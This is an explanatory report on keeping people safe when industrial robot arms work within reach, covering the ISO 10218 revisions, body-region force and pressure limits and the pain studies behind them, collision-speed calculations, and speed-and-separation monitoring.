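# Signalling intent and keeping people safe when robots and people work in physical contact

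## What has to be specified when a robot works within a person's reach?

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable mechanical arm that carries parts or tools around a workplace under automatic control. The first was the Unimate, for which the American engineer George Devol filed a patent in 1954. It could handle parts of up to 500 pounds and was first used in a General Motors die-casting factory, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). For decades afterwards, the usual way to protect people from such robots was a fence between them, with a gate that stopped the robot when opened.

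Many robots now work without a fence separating them from people. They hand people tools, hold parts for them and move close to them. Contact is likely sooner or later, so somebody has to decide beforehand, among other things, how much of it is acceptable.

### An arm at a workbench

For example, a robot arm might be bolted to a factory workbench where a worker is fitting a panel to a frame. The arm takes a screwdriver from a rack and hands it to the worker. Then it lifts the panel and presses it against the frame while the worker drives in the screws. The arm's moving parts weigh 20 kg, excluding the gripper and whatever it is carrying. ISO 10218 (*Robotics — Safety requirements*), the international safety standard for industrial robots, counts those separately as payload.

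Someone has to specify what contact is allowed. On its way to the handover, the robot's arm might bump the worker's forearm, which can swing away. It might also trap a finger between the panel and the frame, which is worse at the same force because the finger can't move away. These two kinds of contact have different limits on force and pressure.

The specification must also cover what the robot shows the worker. When the arm swings out with the screwdriver, the worker wants to know whether it is heading for the left hand or the right, and then whether the gripper has a firm hold on the panel. ISO 10218 has clauses on status indicators and warning devices. A lamp for "automatic mode" is useful, but it doesn't show where the arm will go next.

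The specification also has to cover which corrections the robot must accept. The worker may want to shove the panel two centimetres to the left, say "wait", or hit the stop button. The stop button is easy to specify, but the shove is harder, because an arm that yields to every push cannot hold a panel against a screwdriver, and an arm stiff enough to do that will barely move when someone nudges it. The designer therefore has to decide which pushes count as corrections and which are part of the job.

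Meeting one of these requirements does not ensure that the robot meets the others. For example, an arm can stay under every force limit and still startle a worker into dropping a screwdriver.

### From instruction to motion

Several layers of software sit between a written instruction and a moving arm. The top layer is the task program, which tells a robot which motions to make for a given job. For the handover, it might tell the robot to go to the rack, close the gripper, go to the handover point at a set speed, wait for a tug on the tool, and open the gripper. Someone writes this program for the particular workbench, a role that ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) calls the task programmer. The robot maker's own software runs beneath it. The OPC Foundation, an industry body that standardises how machines exchange data, follows ISO in calling this software the control program, and notes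 that normally only the maker can modify it after installation.

The motion controller, which is part of the maker's software, turns a command such as "go to the handover point" into a path and calculates the angle each joint must have at each instant along it. Many times a second, it compares those angles with the measured ones and adjusts the motors to correct any difference.

The safety functions are separate from all this. A safety function is a control system function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. A typical one is a monitored speed limit, which triggers a stop if the arm moves too fast, whatever the task program is commanding. Others limit the time or distance the arm needs to stop. Some safety functions are outside the robot, in a light curtain or floor scanner that detects a person coming close.

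According to Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, the standard for robot makers required "just a few" functions in its 2011 edition and requires more than 20 in its 2025 edition. Roberta Nelson Shea leads the ISO working group behind the standard and works for Universal Robots, which makes robot arms that work within a person's reach, so the added burden falls on her own employer too. She writes that every manufacturer now has gaps to fill.

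Because a failure of these functions can injure someone, the standards grade them for reliability. The grade, called the performance level (PL), runs from a (least reliable) to e, and each letter stands for a range in the chance of a dangerous failure per hour. Under ISO 13849-1, the general machinery standard that defines the scale, PL d means a chance of between one in ten million and one in a million. At the worse end of that range, the function would fail dangerously about once in 500 years on an arm that runs 2,000 hours a year. PL b allows a chance of up to one in a hundred thousand per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 50 years on the same arm.

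Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2011 and 2025 editions clause by clause. The older edition set PL d as the general requirement for every robot. The newer one splits robots into two classes. An arm is in Class I, and needs only PL b, if its moving parts weigh at most 10 kg, it exerts at most 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag) and it moves no faster than 250 mm per second. An arm that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II and needs PL d. At 20 kg, the workbench arm is in Class II and needs PL d, whatever its force or speed.

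A performance level covers only how reliably a function works. If someone enters the wrong speed limit, a PL d function will enforce it very reliably. The 2025 edition requires checksums on safety settings to detect unauthorised changes, but a person still has to check the settings against the actual job to find any that were wrong from the start.

### Scripts and learned policies

With an ordinary task program, the arm's path is known before the worker walks up to the bench. An engineer can run the handover a hundred times, check that the arm passes the same point at the same speed, and place a force sensor where a collision would be worst. The path can vary somewhat, since a camera may correct the grasp and the program may branch if the rack is empty, but these variations are written into the program, where an engineer can read them.

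A learned policy, by contrast, is a controller trained from data that maps sensor readings to robot actions. The kind that has drawn the most interest is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large learned policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot actions. If someone asks an arm running such a model for the screwdriver, its path will depend on where the screwdriver lies, what else is on the bench, how the request is phrased, and perhaps how the light falls, so the engineer has no list of paths to review.

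*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the risks of vision-language-action models, describes how a model controlling a factory robot could misread an instruction, hallucinate an object or produce an unexpected motion plan, sending the arm into the space where someone is working. The survey identifies the key question as whether safety-certified control layers can constrain the model's decisions. It lists the tension between flexible models and deterministic certification as a core barrier to industrial use.

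Part of the answer follows from the layering of the control system. A learned policy replaces the task program, and the safety functions can stay where they were. A speed limit of 250 mm per second stops the arm when it exceeds that speed, whether a script or a neural network produced the command. But the limit doesn't control whether the arm holds out the screwdriver blade first. In the scripted handover, a programmer set the screwdriver's orientation once and an engineer could check it, whereas a learned policy generates it anew each time.

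### The ISO 10218 family

This report will refer often to the rules in ISO 10218, which has two parts. Part 1 is for robot makers. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine, since a new arm has no gripper and no assigned task. Part 2 is for integrators, the firms or people who build a robot into a working application and must show that it is safe. Nelson Shea points out that Part 2 applies to whoever does the integration. That includes a factory that buys an arm and sets it up with its own staff, even if it doesn't think of itself as an integrator.

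The integrator's main duty is the risk assessment, the documented process of listing hazards, estimating their risk and deciding how to reduce it. The 2025 edition refers to ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, for the method, but requires the assessment to cover more kinds of task. Hartmann and colleagues count 22, from commissioning to disposal, up from 10 before. At the workbench, the integrator has to consider the person who changes the gripper or reinstalls the software, as well as the person using the screwdriver.

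The integrator's finished installation is called a robot cell. Despite the name, it does not need a cage, because scanners or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead.

ISO published Part 1 of ISO 10218 in 2006. In 2011 it revised Part 1 and added Part 2, which named four ways for a person and a robot to share a space but gave almost no detail on how to do it. Companies put robot arms next to people anyway. In 2016 ISO added limits on force, pressure and speed in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, which has lower standing than a full standard. For the next nine years, integrators had to work from both the standard and the specification.

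New editions of both parts of ISO 10218 appeared in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95 and Part 2 from 72 to 223, by the count in Rocking Robots' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard*. Much of the growth in Part 2 is material from ISO/TS 15066. The introduction to Part 2 refers to "most of the requirements", so Hartmann and colleagues slightly overstate the change when they write that the new edition has absorbed the specification fully. Nelson Shea expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a standard of its own eventually. Both parts also gained cybersecurity requirements, because an intruder who can reprogram an arm remotely can move it while someone is standing beside it.

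The older edition is being phased out. The European foreword to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British printing of Part 2, gives national standards bodies until March 2027 to withdraw any conflicting standard.

ISO 10218 applies only to workplaces that keep the public out and where the people near the robot are working adults. It covers a robot arm handing someone a screwdriver at a workbench in such a workplace, but not the same arm doing the same task in a kitchen or a hospital ward.

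### Why the standard dropped the "collaborative robot"

Manufacturers have long sold certain arms as collaborative robots, or cobots, meaning arms fit to work beside people. The 2011 edition of the standard's Part 2 also defined the collaborative robot as a type of machine, and in 2021 ISO's vocabulary still described collaboration as work by "purposely designed robots" and a person in the same space. The 2025 edition does not use the term "collaborative robot", and its introduction explains why: "Only the application can be developed, verified and validated as a collaborative application."

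An application here means the robot, gripper, workpieces, task program and any supporting machinery taken together. It is collaborative if a person and the robot are inside the same safeguarded space for at least part of the sequence, even if the rest is ordinary automation.

The argument for the change is good. According to BSI's text of Part 2, a small payload can be harmful, like a hot metal bolt, and a large one harmless, like a box of paper tissues. Suppose the workbench arm hands over tissues in the morning and a screwdriver in the afternoon. Its motors and speed limit are the same, but the risk is very different. A manufacturer who labels the arm "collaborative" has never seen the workbench, so the label can't guarantee that the afternoon's task is safe.

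The choice of robot still matters. Part 1 has a clause on capabilities for collaborative applications, and an arm with a well-made built-in force limit leaves the integrator much less to do. Even when the maker can vouch for that limit, only the integrator can vouch for the handover.

Hartmann and colleagues expect the extra measurement and paperwork to raise engineering costs even for simple applications, though they give no figures. They think the increase may put some firms off collaborative robots where close contact is not strictly necessary, but they also think the leading manufacturers had already adopted much of what the standard now requires. Because the task program is part of the application, replacing it with a learned policy replaces part of what the integrator validated, and this causes much of the later trouble.

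The new edition keeps all four ways of sharing a space that the 2011 edition named, though it now lists one of them among the general safety functions. In a monitored standstill, the arm stays powered while a safety function checks that it does not move, which suits an arm that only has to hold a panel. In hand-guided control, the worker moves the arm by hand, for instance to line the panel up with its holes. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm so that it halts before a person can reach it, so the worker would take the screwdriver from an arm at rest. Power and force limiting lets a moving arm touch the worker but keeps the force and pressure of the contact below set limits.

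## How hard may a robot touch a person, and where do the limits come from?

Power and force limiting is the only one of the four methods that allows a moving arm to hit a person, so it needs limits on how hard the contact can be. Annex M of Part 2 of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 lists these limits for 29 places on the body, from the forehead to the calf. The annex is "informative", which means it is guidance and not a requirement. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that the binding text refers integrators to it, and that the new edition requires them to measure contact forces and pressures. An integrator who ignored the table would have to justify using other limits.

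### Clamping and impact, force and pressure

The standard uses "quasi-static contact" for clamping, as when the panel traps a finger, and "transient contact" for an impact lasting under half a second, such as a bump on a forearm that can swing away.

For both kinds of contact, the table limits force and pressure, which is force divided by the area it acts on, and a contact that exceeds either limit fails. A padded robot elbow leaning on someone's chest can overload the tissue underneath or push the person over while producing hardly any pressure, so a pressure limit alone would not prevent this. A force limit alone is not enough either, because the corner of a bracket can hurt at a few newtons.

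ISO took its table from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), which printed it in full in *Collaborative robot systems* (2017). Some of the table's values are below. A force of 140 newtons (N) is roughly the weight of a 14 kg suitcase, and 100 N/cm² is the pressure of 10 kg resting on a patch the size of a fingernail.

| Place on the body | Force, clamped | Peak pressure, clamped | Force, brief impact |
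|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 N | 130 N/cm² | no extra allowance |
| Chewing muscle (face) | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | no extra allowance |
| Breastbone (chest) | 140 N | 120 N/cm² | 280 N |
| Forearm muscle | 160 N | 180 N/cm² | 320 N |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 140 N | 190 N/cm² | 280 N |
| Pad of the non-dominant forefinger | 140 N | 270 N/cm² | 280 N |

From the neck down, both limits double for a brief impact. They don't double for the head and face, because the layout is supposed to keep the robot away from both, even under foreseeable misuse. Where an integrator can't fully ensure that, DGUV wants the remaining contacts kept to a minimum and measured, and rules out any contact with the eyes or larynx. The 2025 edition also requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the head and face. At the workbench, keeping the arm's path below the worker's chin isn't enough, because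 the worker may lean over to see a screw hole or bend down for a dropped screw, and DGUV lists both as movements to expect.

### From a force to a speed

Programmers set a robot's speed, so a permitted force must be converted into a permitted speed. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct the conversion from the 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066. The conversion treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses m_R and m_H represent the robot and the body part, and the spring, with stiffness k, represents the soft tissue.

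The robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest. The spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed, which conservation of momentum fixes at m_R v / (m_R + m_H). At that instant the spring is at its shortest and the force is at its peak. Some of the robot's original kinetic energy is still motion. The rest is in the tissue, and subtracting one from the other gives

energy in the tissue = ½ μ v², where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H.

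The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F holds energy F²/2k. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the speed gives

v = F / √(μk).

A jointed arm does not strike with its whole mass. ISO/TS 15066 allows a simplified estimate of the effective mass, m_R, which *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives as half the mass of the moving parts plus the payload. The workbench arm has 20 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg payload, so its m_R is 11 kg.

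The specification models a hand as a 0.6 kg mass with a stiffness of 75 N/mm. The reduced mass is then 0.57 kg, and at 280 N the permitted speed is 1.36 m/s, about walking pace. It models the chest as a 40 kg mass with a stiffness of 25 N/mm, which raises the reduced mass to 8.6 kg. The permitted speed falls to 0.60 m/s, although the force limit is the same and the chest is softer, because a torso gives way much less than a hand when the arm hits it. The energy is small in both cases. At the limit, the hand absorbs about half a joule, as much as a 1 kg bag of sugar delivers after falling 5 cm.

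In this model, the force on the hand peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact, and the force on the chest after about 29 milliseconds. Few robot arms could detect contact with a hand and brake within 4 milliseconds, so the arm must already be moving slowly enough when it touches the person. A force sensor that stops the arm after contact mainly protects against what follows, such as clamping.

A hand clamped against the frame can't recoil, so the reduced mass becomes the robot's full 11 kg. The arm must then approach at no more than 0.31 m/s to hold the first peak to 280 N, and the force must drop to 140 N within half a second. To stay under 140 N throughout, the arm would have to approach at 0.15 m/s.

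The same formula gives very different speed limits depending on whether the hand can move. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) gives permitted speeds of 0.13 m/s for a Universal Robots arm and 0.16 m/s for a KUKA arm when the hand is clamped, and 0.26 and 0.32 m/s when it isn't. But the formula gives those unclamped figures only if the hand still can't move. With a free hand of 0.6 kg, it allows both arms about 1.35 m/s, four to five times the paper's unclamped figures.

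The model is also crude because it has only one dimension and one linear spring, and it ignores friction. It assumes that nothing pushes on the robot during the impact, whereas a real arm's motors may keep driving it forward. The half-the-mass shortcut ignores the arm's pose, though Zanella and colleagues stress that effective mass depends on pose and on the direction of the blow. If the workbench arm had an effective mass of only 3 kg in some pose, the limit for the chest would rise from 0.60 to 1.06 m/s, so the shortcut can make a factory run the arm much more slowly than necessary. The limit for the hand would barely change, from 1.36 to 1.45 m/s, because the hand's own small mass dominates the sum. Near full stretch, the arm's effective mass can exceed 11 kg, and then the shortcut allows too much speed.

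### Where the numbers came from

The pressure limits and the force limits have different origins, as DGUV's notes to the table explain.

The pressure limits come from experiments on volunteers. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66 at the University of Mainz. Of these, 57 were men and 40 worked in the metal industry. A machine called an algometer pressed a small probe with rounded edges against each of the 29 places with steadily rising force. The volunteer pressed a button when the pressure turned into pain, and a film on the probe recorded how the pressure was distributed. The volunteers went through three rounds, and the study took 12,047 measurements in total.

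Pain thresholds varied widely, mostly because of differences between individual volunteers. On the pad of the non-dominant forefinger, the median volunteer felt pain at a peak pressure of 185 N/cm², but a tenth felt it at 84 N/cm² or less, and another tenth felt it only above 341 N/cm². On the chewing muscle, the median was 66 N/cm². Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds than others, and age made little difference.

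To set a single limit from such a spread, ISO used the third quartile, the value that three quarters of the volunteers' thresholds fell below. By that definition, a clamping contact exactly at the pressure limit would have hurt about three volunteers in four, although descriptions of the limits usually call them the onset of pain. The limit for the forefinger pad is 270 N/cm², well above the median threshold of 185 N/cm².

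The force limits come from a literature review in which DGUV's research institute, the IFA, searched 180 publications for the forces at which injury begins. The criterion was harm below grade 1 (minor) on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade accident injuries. The table's pressure column therefore guards against pain, while its force column guards against slight injury. The doubling for brief impacts rests on two older publications, which supported a factor of at least two. DGUV judged the force limits and the doubling "sufficiently conservative" and noted that further research was in preparation.

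### What later volunteers felt

DGUV also paid for three studies that the Fraunhofer IFF, an engineering institute in Magdeburg, ran with the local university's doctors between 2015 and 2019. Behrens and Pliske (2019) report them in *Human-Robot Collaboration*. More than a hundred volunteers took part. For clamping, the team used the same type of algometer as the Mainz researchers. For impacts, it built a pendulum weighing roughly 6 or 16 kg and swung it a little faster each time until the volunteer reported slight pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense up before the blow. Adding a blunt, foam-covered probe to the semi-sharp one let the team measure force limits directly instead of estimating them from the literature.

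Taking the third quartile again, their force values compare with the standard's as follows.

| Place on the body | Clamped, standard | Clamped, Behrens and Pliske | Impact, standard | Impact, Behrens and Pliske |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 140 N | 140 N | 280 N | 250 N |
| Forearm muscle | 160 N | 100 N | 320 N | 170 N |
| Breastbone | 140 N | 90 N | 280 N | 110 N |
| Chewing muscle | 65 N | 50 N | none given | 70 N |

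The standard's limit is about right for the hand but too high for the chest, which hurt in an impact at well under half the allowed force. The standard doubles the clamping limit to get the impact limit, but the measured multiplier for the chest was only 1.2. Across the body, the multiplier ranged from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at the end joint of the dominant forefinger, so a uniform doubling is too generous in some places and too strict in others. With 110 N as the force limit for the chest, the speed formula lowers the workbench arm's limit there from 0.60 to 0.24 m/s.

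An integrator who keeps to the standard's force limits therefore can't promise that a bump will be painless. The measurements don't prove that an arm moving at 0.60 m/s would injure anyone's chest, because they stopped at pain, while the standard's force limits are meant to prevent injury.

The standard's limits for the neck are more worrying. It allows 150 N when the neck is clamped and 300 N in an impact. The doctors advising the Magdeburg team refused to let it test the neck muscle, because a load there could reach nerves that control vital functions and make the volunteer faint. Behrens and Pliske therefore estimated the limits from the neighbouring chewing muscle, and arrived at 60 N clamped and 80 N in an impact.

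Behrens and Pliske also dispute the Mainz pressures. When a control group of 11 people repeated the Mainz clamping test, they felt pain at similar forces but at much lower pressures. For the palm of the dominant hand, the third quartile was about 70 N/cm², compared with 260 N/cm² in the standard. The group was small compared with the hundred people tested in Mainz, but if both groups felt pain at similar forces, the gap probably came from converting the film's readings into pressures rather than from differences between the volunteers. Combining the Mainz pressures for clamping with the Magdeburg pressures for impact also implies that the belly tolerates less than half as much pressure in a quick knock as in a slow squeeze, although other evidence suggests that brief loads hurt less. They conclude that the Mainz values do not represent people's pain thresholds, and recommend replacing them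 in future standards.

DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that the results went to the standards committees for the next revision, but according to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 edition kept the 2016 limits unchanged. ISO has since begun work on a successor, which DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists as ISO/AWI 15066-1, a project on biomechanical thresholds and data started in June 2025. Until it is finished, integrators working from Annex M are using force estimates even though better measurements exist, and this matters most for the chest.

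### Pain, injury and who was in the sample

One complaint is that the limits are far too strict, because contact can hurt without causing injury. Crash tests lend this some support. In 2007, Sami Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center drove a lightweight robot arm into car-industry crash dummies. Blunt blows to an unsupported head at up to 2 m/s scored far below the levels that carmakers associate with serious head injury. If the limits only had to prevent skull fractures, the workbench arm could move several times faster.

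But the limits are set lower than that, which is reasonable. A score designed for car crashes doesn't measure injuries as minor as a split lip, and it assumes that the head is free to move, not pinned against a wall. People wouldn't accept a job where a robot arm struck them hard every hour, even if the blows caused no serious injury. The pain studies also suggest that keeping contact near the onset of pain leaves a decent margin before real damage. Muttray and colleagues found 16 small bruises, all on the pelvis, thigh or calf, in 12,047 measurements. The Magdeburg team found that the forces that cause pain are much lower than those that cause severe injury.

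The table doesn't account for how often contact happens. One bump of 250 N on the back of the hand is a nuisance, but fifty in a shift would be more serious. The standard treats contact as something to avoid, so its limits are a safeguard rather than an allowance. DGUV therefore tells integrators to minimise contact even when every instance is within the limits. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft on machinery in general, goes further by sorting contacts into five groups by type and frequency, and by limiting energy per square centimetre as well as force and pressure.

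The other complaint is that the volunteers were all healthy adults of working age. Muttray and colleagues warn that their results do not readily apply to people who are ill. Later work has the same gap: *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* excluded people with diabetes, hypertension or asthma, among other conditions. ISO 10218 covers only adult workers, so the table doesn't need to account for children and pensioners, but leaving out people who are ill is harder to justify because plenty of people with diabetes work in factories. IFA's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes the Mainz volunteers as a representative group, but their health can't have been representative.

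The share of metalworkers looks like less of a problem. Their higher thresholds at Mainz might have raised the limits for everyone else, but Behrens and Pliske found no significant difference between industrial workers and other people, and stopped recruiting by occupation.

### What a screwdriver does to a force limit

Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Nelson Shea asked a robot safety conference in 2016 whether a "wimpy" robot handling a knife would be an acceptable collaborative application.

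The same problem arises in a milder form at the workbench. The tip of a flat screwdriver might measure 6 mm by 1 mm, an area of 0.06 cm². If the arm pressed it into the worker's palm with the 140 N that the force limit allows, the pressure would be about 2,300 N/cm², nine times the limit for the palm. To stay within the pressure limit, the arm could push with only 16 N, or 31 N in a brief impact. The pressure limit is stricter than the force limit for any contact area on the palm smaller than about half a square centimetre.

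Even 16 N may not be safe. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that the pressure limits apply only when a semi-sharp part clamps the body. The Magdeburg team's semi-sharp probe had edges rounded to a radius of 2 mm, which is blunter than any useful screwdriver. Tests with a rounded probe can show when people feel pain, but not when a point breaks the skin.

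The objection is valid, and the remedy is in the design of the application. The arm can carry the screwdriver with its tip turned away from the worker and present it handle first, or the gripper can cover the tip until the worker takes hold. DGUV recommends rounding and padding whatever might touch someone, turning edges away from people while the robot moves, and keeping fast motions away from sensitive parts of the body.

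The panel needs the same attention because its edge is thin. An edge 1 mm thick lying across 15 mm of a finger touches 0.15 cm². At the limit for the end joint of the non-dominant forefinger, 220 N/cm², the arm may press with only 33 N. In DGUV's experience, the design usually depends on clamping of the hands and lower arms, and the deciding figure is usually the pressure at the edges of tools and workpieces. In 2017 it considered large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for this way of working. Folding the panel's edge or covering it with a rubber strip could protect the worker's fingers more than slowing the arm.

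### Measuring a collision

The integrator has to show that the real application stays within the limits, which involves having the robot hit a measuring instrument. Annex N of the 2025 standard describes this test. ISO/PAS 5672, a 2023 specification, covers test methods for the same measurements.

The instrument imitates a body part. It has a plate on a spring, a rubber pad that represents soft tissue, a force sensor and a film that records pressure. The integrator takes the worst contacts from the risk assessment, puts the instrument where the hand or arm would be, and runs the robot into it at full working speed. (Choosing those places is straightforward when the robot's path is fixed, and a later section covers paths that vary.) The integrator has to switch off any force or speed limit that is not a safety function, or assume the worst case in the test, because such a limit might fail.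 DGUV asks for at least 1,000 readings a second. For a clamping contact, the integrator compares the lasting force with the clamping limit and any short peak with the higher limit for brief impacts. If a reading is too high, the integrator usually lowers the force and speed settings first, then changes the shape or padding of the part.

DGUV calls for the instrument to be fixed in place, even when it stands in for a hand that could swing away, so that the results are repeatable. By the two-mass model, the workbench arm at 1.36 m/s would exert 280 N on a free hand and about 1,230 N on a fixed instrument of the same stiffness. An integrator who compares the raw reading with the limit will slow the arm to about 0.31 m/s, which errs on the safe side but is about three quarters slower than the formula allows.

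The choice of spring is another source of disagreement. DGUV's 2017 guide reports that changing springs altered the measured forces only slightly. Where the head and neck are out of the robot's reach, it lets integrators use the hand's stiff 75 N/mm spring for every body part. For impacts, the model predicts a larger effect, with the peak force rising by about 70 per cent when the stiff spring replaces the chest's 25 N/mm one. The IFA later published a conversion table, explaining that users have to convert the force they measure because some body regions differ in stiffness from the instruments' springs. It has also built an instrument whose mechanical properties are closer to those of a human body.

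A force measurement is valid only for the application as it was when tested. DGUV recommends a yearly inspection and lists worn joints and brakes, crashes, new parts and program edits among the reasons the forces may have changed.

### Robots too weak to do much harm

The 2025 edition accepts less reliable safety functions for Class I robots, which are light, slow arms that exert at most 50 N. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, this class is meant for robots that pose no significant hazard on a reasonable assessment, and the vast majority of robots will fall into Class II.

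The 50 N figure is consistent with the table, where the lowest force limit for any part of the body is 65 N, for the face. It is also close to the lowest value that Behrens and Pliske measured for blunt clamping, about 50 N. A Class I arm can hardly exceed a force limit even when its safety functions fail, so a higher failure rate matters less.

The classes concern the arm without a tool, however, so a Class I robot needs the same care with tools as any other. A force of 50 N on a screwdriver tip produces a pressure of more than 800 N/cm², over three times the clamping limit for the palm. The workbench arm is in Class II, and its speed-limiting function has to meet PL d. That function holds the arm to 0.60 m/s near the worker's chest, or to 0.24 m/s if the integrator prefers the newer data.

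## How close may a moving robot come before it must slow or stop?

Holding an arm to 0.24 m/s all day wastes time when nobody is within its reach. Speed and separation monitoring lets the arm run fast until someone approaches. Because the arm should stop before anyone can touch it, its speed no longer depends on the force limits, so the method also works for heavy robots that could not meet those limits at any useful speed. Instead, the integrator has to set a separation distance that leaves the arm enough room to stop.

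### The protective separation distance

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before the person reaches it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066 as a sum of six terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and brakes.
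- S_r is how far the robot travels while it reacts.
- S_s is the robot's braking distance.
- C is the intrusion allowance, the distance a body part can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 puts this formula in Annex L of Part 2. Hartmann and colleagues note that this annex is normative, meaning binding. The table of force limits is only guidance, so an integrator has less room to argue about distances than about forces.

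If no sensor measures the person's speed, the integrator has to assume one. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give 1.6 m/s for distances above half a metre and 2.0 m/s for shorter distances, where a person can reach out. Both speeds come from ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective sensors. ISO 13855 also sets the intrusion allowance for a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when something breaks one. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives this allowance as C = 8(d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects a 14 mm finger needs no allowance, while one that detects only objects of 30 mm or more needs 128 mm.

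*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical set of values. The arm takes 0.15 seconds to react and brakes at 2.5 m/s², and a single allowance of 0.25 m covers intrusion and uncertainty. At 1 m/s, the arm travels 0.15 m while reacting and another 0.20 m during the 0.4 seconds it takes to brake. A person walks 0.88 m in those 0.55 seconds. With the allowance, the total separation is 1.48 m, and the person's walk makes up about 60 per cent of it.

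A robot that reacts and stops faster can work much closer to people. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) describes an arm with a top speed of 5 m/s that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100 milliseconds. It gives a separation distance of 0.236 m, before any allowance for the sensor. The true figure is probably higher, because the calculation uses a braking distance of 50 mm, while an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 100 milliseconds travels 250 mm. With that correction the distance is 0.44 m, which is still short for such a fast arm.

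### From a distance to a speed

While the robot is running, its controller has the opposite problem. It knows the current distance d and needs the highest safe speed v. An arm that brakes evenly at a rate a takes v/a seconds to stop and travels v²/2a while doing so. If T is the reaction time, v_h is the person's speed and C now stands for all the allowances together, the sum becomes

d = v_h(T + v/a) + vT + v²/2a + C.

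Multiplying by 2a and collecting the terms in v gives a quadratic equation:

v² + 2(v_h + aT)v + 2a·v_h·T + 2a(C − d) = 0.

Its positive root is the permitted speed:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² − 2a(C − d)) − aT − v_h.

With Parma and colleagues' settings and a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the formula gives these speeds:

| Distance to the person | Permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.08 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.41 m/s |
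| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.13 m/s |
| 0.49 m or less | 0 |

Few factories run this calculation continuously. Installations often use fixed zones or only check whether anyone is present, according to *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's own test cell, the arm stops when a person is within 0.6 m. It runs at a quarter of full speed when the person is between 0.6 and 0.8 m away, half speed out to 1.2 m, three-quarters speed out to 1.6 m, and full speed beyond that.

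### Why the arm cannot reach a waiting hand

The formula requires the arm to stop about half a metre from the worker, so an arm that follows only this rule cannot hand over a screwdriver. Better sensing reduces this distance but does not eliminate it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that continuously track the whole body and calculate everywhere the person could get to before the robot stops. These methods let a robot keep working with someone about 0.2 m away.

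One solution is a monitored standstill, in which the arm holds out the screwdriver and stays still while the worker reaches over and takes it. *Trends of Human-Robot Collaboration in Industry Contexts* uses the older name, "safety-rated monitored stop". The motors stay on, so the arm can resume its program without a restart when the worker withdraws. If the worker wants to shift a panel that the arm is holding, the arm needs hand-guided control or force limiting instead.

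The other solution is to switch from distance monitoring to force limiting as the arm approaches. The standard's force limits would let the workbench arm hit the worker's chest at 0.60 m/s, and the distance formula requires a lower speed than that only within 1.04 m of the worker. The arm could slow to 0.60 m/s by the time it gets that close and hold that speed from there, relying on force limiting. An integrator who prefers the newer pain data would have it slow to 0.24 m/s, which it would reach 0.69 m from the worker. The arm may have to move even more slowly over the last stretch if it could trap a hand. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) and Bricher and Müller both combine distance monitoring and force limiting in this way, and a robot that moves a tool into someone's hand needs a similar combination.

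### What the rule costs in productivity

Whether slowing near people saves or loses time depends on what it is compared with. Bricher and Müller had an arm tighten three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. With no sensor to detect the person, the arm had to stay at a force-limited 50 mm/s throughout, and each cycle took 35.1 seconds. With a laser scanner that slowed the arm only when someone was near, the cycle took 27.0 seconds. With a camera and a neural network that located individual body parts, it took 22.8 seconds. In this task, distance monitoring saved time compared with relying on force limits alone. The experiment didn't include an unrestricted robot, so it doesn't show how much slower the arm was than it would have been in a fenced cell.

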